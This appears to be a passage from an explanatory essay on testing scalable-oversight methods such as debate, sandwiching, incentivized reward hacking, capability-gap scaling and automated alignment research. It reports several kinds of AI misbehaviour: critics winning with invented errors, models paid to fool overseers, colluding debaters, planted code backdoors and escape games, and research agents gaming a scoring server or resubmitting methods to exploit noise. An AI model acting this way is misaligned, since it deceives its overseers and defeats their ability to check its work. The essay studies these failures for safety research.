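Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics before a weaker judge. Solutions became more accurate there too, but the critics learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking grew worse during training. The two set-ups differed in ways that may matter. Wells and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had nearly mastered the easier problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the experiment limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it room to improve.

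A model can improve while its judge gets worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, points out that the judge only has to be informative on average for the solutions to improve.

| State of the judge | Accepts correct solutions | Accepts wrong solutions | Alice's average gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns to exploit it | 90% | 40% | 0.50 |
| After the critic learns to exploit it | 30% | 5% | 0.25 |
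| When the critic wins every debate | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In the second row, the judge rejects most of the good work, yet Alice still gets more reward by being right. In the last row, she has nothing to learn from, which may be what happened when Bob's critiques had no length limit.

The harm the critic does depends on how the verdicts are used. A judge like the one in the second row can still help train a model, but it would be a poor guide to whether a particular safety assessment is sound, since it rejects 70% of the sound ones. In open-ended work, Alice might also respond by leaving out true claims that are easy to attack, which she has little opportunity to do when solving a mathematics problem.

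### Knowing the truth and getting it across

Kenton and colleagues tested whether Bob, who had been bluffing, could do better if he were rewarded for honesty. They kept Alice fixed and used the answer key to train him. In one version, they rewarded him for saying correctly whether her answer was right, and he learned to do this well. In the other, they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, and he improved only slowly.

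The model could therefore often tell a right answer from a wrong one without being able to convince the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict, but they haven't established which. This is one of the paper's most troubling results for informed oversight, because the evaluator needs to learn what the critic knows.

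Part of the difficulty may come from asking the judge whether the final answer was right. A solution can contain a false step and still reach the right answer, so even after Bob exposed a false step, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself to know how to vote. Asking whether a particular step is valid would bring the judge's task closer to the one in the theorems, and to that of someone evaluating research, who has to judge the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

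### Does the critic need training?

The debate runs train the critic as well as the solver, which takes more compute and, as we have seen, teaches the critic bad habits. An untrained critic that was just as useful would avoid both problems.

Early evidence came from small models. In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*). The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a lone adviser to persuade the judge brought no such gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before training, while the adviser quoted fewer and repeated itself more. The debaters' skills also carried over to another judge. Win rates with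 the two judges correlated at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for advisers, which suggests that the advisers had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

However, rebuttals seemed to contribute little. Judges were just as accurate after a single round, in which neither debater had seen the other's argument.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment examined the critic's part separately. They imitated training by selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, then 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model judged them. To imitate a solver that has learned to win, the researchers calculated what would happen if it drew several solutions and submitted the one that the judge scored highest. With ten draws, the judge's favourite among the 50 has an 18% chance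 of selection:

1 − (49/50)^10 ≈ 18%

It has a 2% chance with one draw. The researchers could strengthen the critic independently by choosing the critiques that most lowered the judge's score.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions for high scores from a judge without critiques made them more persuasive but less accurate. Giving the judge an ordinary critique reversed the decline in accuracy. Replacing that critique with the most damaging of ten made almost no difference, on average, in any of the three subjects. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques was far more useful in most settings than searching for the harshest one.

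This seems to conflict with the preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, where a critic that wasn't trained alongside Alice gave results no better than the judge alone. Both findings could be right, because the methods differ. Selection can only choose among outputs that Sonnet already produces, one problem at a time, so it can't develop a tactic that works on every problem. Alice developed such a tactic in baseline training, and an untrained critic might cope well until that point. Gould and colleagues also warn that their estimates are too noisy to detect small benefits from a stronger critic, and that such benefits might appear only under heavier optimisation.

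The average hides differences between problems. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, because it was more likely to find a specific input on which the program gave the wrong result, which the judge could then check. On another problem, even the best critics couldn't find such an input, and choosing the most persuasive critique made the outcome worse.

### An instruction to mislead and a goal in the weights

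The experiments so far gave the models no goal beyond winning. Kenton and colleagues also tried prompts that told Alice to give a wrong final answer. At the start of training she mostly obeyed, and her accuracy was very low. She didn't deceive carefully, and sometimes wrote openly that she was supposed to get the answer wrong. By the end of training she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and her peak accuracy was similar to that of an Alice who had never received it.

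This happened with and without Bob, so it was an effect of training in general. Debate again did more to keep the judge reliable. In one variant with the weakened judge, both players were prompted to mislead. Alice still reached about the same peak as in ordinary debates, but Bob kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing him.

Training overrode both Bob's instruction to be truthful and Alice's instruction to be wrong. In each case, the model moved towards whatever scored best. The result shows that a reward applied over many steps has more influence than an instruction in a prompt. This would be reassuring about misaligned models only if training could override their goals as it overrode these instructions.

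There are good reasons to doubt that they do. A prompt is text the model reads before it starts work. The model's weights (its parameters) still contain everything it learned about solving problems, so training only has to make it rely on that knowledge and disregard the prompt. Following the instruction also lost Alice points on nearly every problem. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Obeying the prompt then earns 0.3 on average and ignoring it earns 0.9, so every batch pushes the model toward ignoring it.

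A model with a scheming goal in its weights would solve the problems and earn 0.9, just as an honest model would, so the reward would not favor one over the other during training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point about a nice model and a deceptively nice one.

A fault in a model's weights can be hard to remove even when it lowers the model's score. Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained a fault into a critic and found that even a perfect judge corrected it only slowly, and weaker judges corrected it more slowly. The fault was a simple habit and did not involve a plan to survive training.

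Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild and leave learned misalignment to future work. They hope debate will prevent misalignment by removing mistakes in the reward that would otherwise teach a model to cheat, but they don't present it as a cure for a model that is already scheming. In their account of the project, they write that already misaligned debaters could easily collude to fool the judge, so training has to begin with models that don't collude. Developers who rely on debate need to know that their model didn't collude when training began. They can't learn this from the debate scores, because colluding debaters can take turns winning.

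## How can an oversight method be tested where no answer key exists?

The Google DeepMind researchers knew that debate had kept their judge reliable because they could compare its verdicts with an answer key. Developers who want to use debate on safety assessments have no answer key. If they had one, they could train on it and wouldn't need debate. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, a post about experiments on flawed overseers, acknowledges that researchers can't study these methods directly on the tasks they care about, because they wouldn't know whether a model had done them correctly.

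A second evaluator is only a partial substitute for a key. Suppose two evaluators each decide whether 100 safety assessments are sound, and they disagree about ten. In each of those ten cases, one of them must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least 5%. But they could share a blind spot and both be wrong about the other 90. To get stronger evidence, researchers test the method on other tasks that have a key, and then have to argue that the result carries over to the task without one.

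### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who grade the result at the end. For example, a language model has learned from a great deal of medical research, but also from debunked studies and bad advice on social media. People with no medical training would try to get only sound advice out of it, without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. If the experts find mistakes, the researchers change the method and try again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, so that eventually nobody needs the experts.

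Bowman and colleagues ran a first, simplified test of this idea in 2022. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter model but couldn't retrain it, and the researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts. One group answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The other answered QuALITY questions about stories that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, with only five minutes per story.

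| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individual participants with the model covered about 40% of the distance between the model's best score and the experts' on the exam questions:

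(75.4 − 65.6) / (90.0 − 65.6) ≈ 40%

They covered 37% on the stories. These percentages are rough because the exam's expert score is a guess at what a committee of specialists would achieve.

The participants were also overconfident, which is more worrying. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions. An evaluator without an answer key has to decide when a method is reliable enough to use, and these groups would have decided too soon. That decision would be even harder in practice, because participants in the experiment saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues give this as one reason not to conclude that the method would work on more capable models.

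Later experiments with a similar design have had mixed results. Debate closed about 60% of the gap for judges who couldn't read a story, but in the confirmation-bias study, people who researched GPT-4's answers did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

Even a complete success would show only that non-experts can reach the level of experts. To conclude that experts can oversee a model more capable than they are, we have to assume that the experts lack the same kinds of things the non-experts lacked. This is plausible if the experts are short of time or haven't read the right documents, but much less plausible if the model reasons with concepts that no person understands.

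### Does the method reward telling the truth?

A judge can be very accurate without providing any oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical method called OpenTrust, in which the judge believes whatever the model says. In the paper's test on a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was free to choose which answer to defend and chose the right one over 90% of the time. A weak judge using OpenTrust would therefore appear excellent, but only because the model happened to be honest.

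They propose measuring the agent score difference instead. Researchers run the method twice on each question, once with the model defending the true answer and once with it defending a false one. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and *p*_f the probability that it gives the false answer in the second. Then

agent score difference = log *p*ₜ − log *p*_f

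Suppose a model tells a judge whether the largest blood-pressure trial showed a benefit in older patients. A positive value means the model earns more by telling the truth. The last column assumes the model lies 5% of the time.

| Method | Judge's belief in an honest model | Judge's belief in a lying model | Agent score difference | Judge's average belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTrust | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.95 |
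| Method A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Method B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.95 | 0.71 |

The methods rank in opposite orders in the last two columns. A developer looking only at the judge's average belief in the truth would choose OpenTrust, which gives the model no incentive to be honest. Method B gives the model the strongest incentive to be honest, and its judge would still do well if the model began lying much more often.

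Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as the debaters and advisers. They used a version based on squared errors, where the highest possible score is 2 and a score of 0 means that lying is rewarded as much as honesty. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. A judge who answered alone scored 1.24, which here means that the model is rewarded more for agreeing with what the judge already believes. A judge who read one argument scored 1.23, but a judge who could question the adviser scored only 0.28 to 0.37, apparently because the conversation gave a dishonest adviser more chances to manipulate the judge. With so few problems, all of them easy, debate's small lead over the unaided judge is weak evidence, but the poor result for questioning an adviser is harder to dismiss.

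This measure still needs an answer key, because somebody has to know which answer is false, but it doesn't depend on how often current models lie. We do have to assume that a model lies as skilfully when researchers tell it to as a misaligned model would for its own reasons. A high average can also hide a few questions on which a model does better by lying. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at a method's worst scores as well as its average.

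### Paying a model to fool its overseer

Ordinary training is a weak way to find an overseer's mistakes, because it doesn't favor good work over bad work that earns the same score. Suppose an overseer gives 7 to both an honest draft of the literature review and a false one, while a better-informed reference overseer gives the honest draft 7 and the false one 4. Whether the model learns to write honest or false drafts is then a matter of luck. If it learns to write honest ones, the overseer will look more reliable than it is.

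The experiments in *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* remove this luck by paying the model to please its overseer while scoring badly with the reference overseer. A simple reward of this kind is

reward = overseer's score + 0.75 × (overseer's score − reference score)

The honest draft still earns 7, but the false one earns 7 + 0.75 × 3 = 9.25. If the model keeps producing good work despite this incentive, the overseer probably makes few mistakes that the model can find.

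The researchers used a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses the words closest in meaning to the clue and stops when it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words the program guessed. The overseers were also programs, so the researchers could give them known flaws. One ignored two of the four bad words, and another underrated how close two of them were to the clue. Some overseers had help: sometimes the model had to list the good words it was aiming at, or a trained critic could name a bad word that the program would pick before one of them.

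The table gives the true scores of the trained model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and of a simple search program that sampled possible clues and kept the one with the highest reward.

| Overseer's flaw and help | Model with ordinary reward | Model paid to mislead | Search program paid to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw, no help | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.09 |
| Ignores two bad words, no help | 2.78 | 1.73 | 1.12 |
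| Ignores two bad words, model lists its targets | 2.70 | 2.35 | 1.09 |
| Ignores two bad words, critic | 2.95 | 2.87 | 3.07 |
| Underrates two bad words, critic | 2.60 | 2.40 | 1.16 |

In the second row, rewarding the model for misleading lowered its true score by more than a third. The overseer's score fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, so developers who saw only that score would have noticed very little of the drop.

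The critic solved the problem of ignored words, because the overseer had only to compare the words that the critic named. It couldn't correct an overseer who made that comparison badly. The trained model hardly exploited this second weakness, but the search program did. It also did far more damage than the trained model when the overseer relied on a list of targets. A method can therefore pass this test because the model wasn't good enough at finding the overseer's mistakes. (The post suggests that the search program may also have exploited random quirks of the program that guessed the words.)

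The game is also an easy case for critics because, as a commenter on the post points out, the most damaging objection is always the correct one, which is to name the bad word closest to the clue. In the DeepMind training study, by contrast, the critic could win by inventing mistakes. The same commenter notes that a test for sandbagging would need a different reward, one that encourages the model to do as badly as possible while keeping the overseer's score above some minimum.

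This is still a better test of the worst case than ordinary training. But the researchers need the reference overseer to calculate the reward, so they can run the test only on tasks where they have something close to an answer key. To extend the result to a misaligned model, we have to assume that the misaligned model is no better than the tested model at finding the overseer's mistakes.

### What happens as the capability gap grows?

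An overseer that copes with a slightly stronger model may fail against a much stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens in four games between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and an opponent, which they call Houdini:

- In Debate, a judge who can't see the source text decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects the code.
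- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one secret killer among them.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides whether it succeeded.

They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If Houdini's rating is *d* points above the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

The Guard's chance of winning is 50% when the ratings are equal and 9% when it is 400 points behind. The study then compared each model's rating in a game with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. In Debate, greater general ability helped judges but not debaters. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more than the inspector, mostly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

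Developers could try to bridge a large capability gap in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues calculate when this helps. Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds one point in the game. Suppose the overseer also has a 400-point advantage in the game when the two sides are equally capable.

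| Number of stages | Chance that each stage succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller gaps make each stage safer but require more stages, each of which could fail. If the overseer had no advantage in the game, a single stage would be best, and it would succeed only 1% of the time.

Using the slopes they measured and the best number of stages for each game, Engels and colleagues estimated the success rates for a gap of 400 points:

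| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate appears to work best, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

These numbers don't estimate the chance of losing control of a real system. The models were playing roles assigned by their prompts, and the overseers in Backdoor Code and Wargames had no helpers. The calculation also assumes that a model becomes a trustworthy overseer once it has lost to the previous one, but catching a model that plants a backdoor doesn't remove its reason for planting one. Still, the results are a good reason to test any oversight method across several capability gaps, because success at one gap is weak evidence of how fast the method will deteriorate as the gap grows. Any extrapolation beyond the largest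 gap tested assumes that the trend continues.

### Training on imperfect labels and hoping for the best

Developers who can't score the hard task correctly could also train on the best labels they have and rely on the model to generalise beyond the mistakes in those labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced an experiment for studying this, called weak-to-strong generalisation. A weak model labels the training examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The stronger model would usually be more accurate than the weak one if it trained on correct answers instead, and researchers measure the fraction of that gap it closes using the weak labels. This fraction is called the performance gap recovered.

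Researchers hope the student can already do the task and needs the labels only to learn which task to do. But it could also learn to predict the teacher's mistakes, as the human simulator in the diamond example learned to predict what people would believe.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train the student. Two of the researchers first spent seven days adjusting four existing methods for a task in which the student picks the better of two chatbot replies. Their best result recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

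The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made results worse in coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They may have adapted it badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own judgements. But these results show that a method can fail to carry over from one task with an answer key to another.

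The answer key also helped the agents a great deal. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the labels and returned a score. Some of them extracted labels by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. Others noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, or ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They were able to detect and disqualify the entries only because they understood what a legitimate solution looked like.

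Anthropic says it chose this problem because success on it has a single objective measure. It hopes that a sufficiently general method could later train agents to evaluate fuzzier research. But a server that held the correct answers guided the search for a method that trains without those answers, and fuzzier research has no such server.

### Automated work on known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gave agents a problem closer to the one developers care about. The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had to train small open models to reduce one of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, flattery or revealing private information. For each kind, the agents were scored on three to five public benchmarks. The researchers also checked the results with another benchmark, hidden from the agents, and with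 Petri, an automated auditing tool that puts a model into scenarios designed to bring out misbehaviour.

The highest-scoring method for each failure improved results on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also improved the Petri results in almost every case, and the hidden-benchmark gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the researchers had agents optimise for a single benchmark, the results didn't generalise. This suggests that it is much better to optimise for several different imperfect measures than for one.

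The agents also beat the best ideas from experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people submitted any. That comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the people couldn't. An agent's best score was also the highest of about 150 noisy measurements, so some of its lead was luck. A monitoring system confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in two-thirds of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate of confirmed cheating is weak evidence about agents that are.

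In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the model trained on this data scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for only about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet was optimising for that score, so the comparison probably understates the gap between the two models.

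Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or audits can measure. They point out that agents have nothing to work on when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A safety assessment has to cover those failures too.

### Which results carry over?

Bad results on tasks with an answer key carry over to tasks without one more easily than good results, which need stronger assumptions. If a judge accepts persuasive nonsense in mathematics, where we can check, we should expect it to do the same in a safety assessment unless we have some reason to think safety assessments are easier to judge.

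| Result where there is an answer key | What we would like to conclude where there is none | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of claims contains no errors | Few of the unchecked claims are false | They come from the same set, and the model couldn't tell which ones would be in the sample |
| Non-experts with helpers match experts | Experts with helpers can oversee a model more capable than they are | Experts lack the same kinds of things as non-experts |
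| Truth earns more than lying | A misaligned model will earn more by being honest | It lies no better than the models in the test, and the judge's mistakes are no worse on the new task |
| A model paid to fool the overseer fails | A misaligned model will fail too | It is no better at finding the overseer's mistakes |
| Oversight works across several capability gaps | It will work across a larger one | The trend continues |
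| Training improves performance on hidden tests | It also improves work that nobody can check | The model treats both kinds of work alike |

More testing makes the results in the first column more certain but does little to support the assumptions in the last column. For example, if a method makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen tasks, we learn a lot about how it would do on other tasks from the same source but little about how it would do on tasks from a different one.

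Researchers can still test some of the assumptions. They can leave out a whole field that has an answer key, predict how well a method will work there, and check the prediction against the key. If their predictions are usually right, they have some reason to trust their prediction for a field without a key. The results in coding and on Claude Sonnet 4 suggest such predictions are not yet reliable.

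The assumption in the last row is the hardest to test. Developers could give a model work that appears impossible to check but whose answer they secretly know, such as an unpublished result or a review with a planted flaw. If the model does worse on this work than on equally hard work it expects them to check, the assumption is false. If it does equally well, it may treat both kinds of work alike, or it may have recognised the test.
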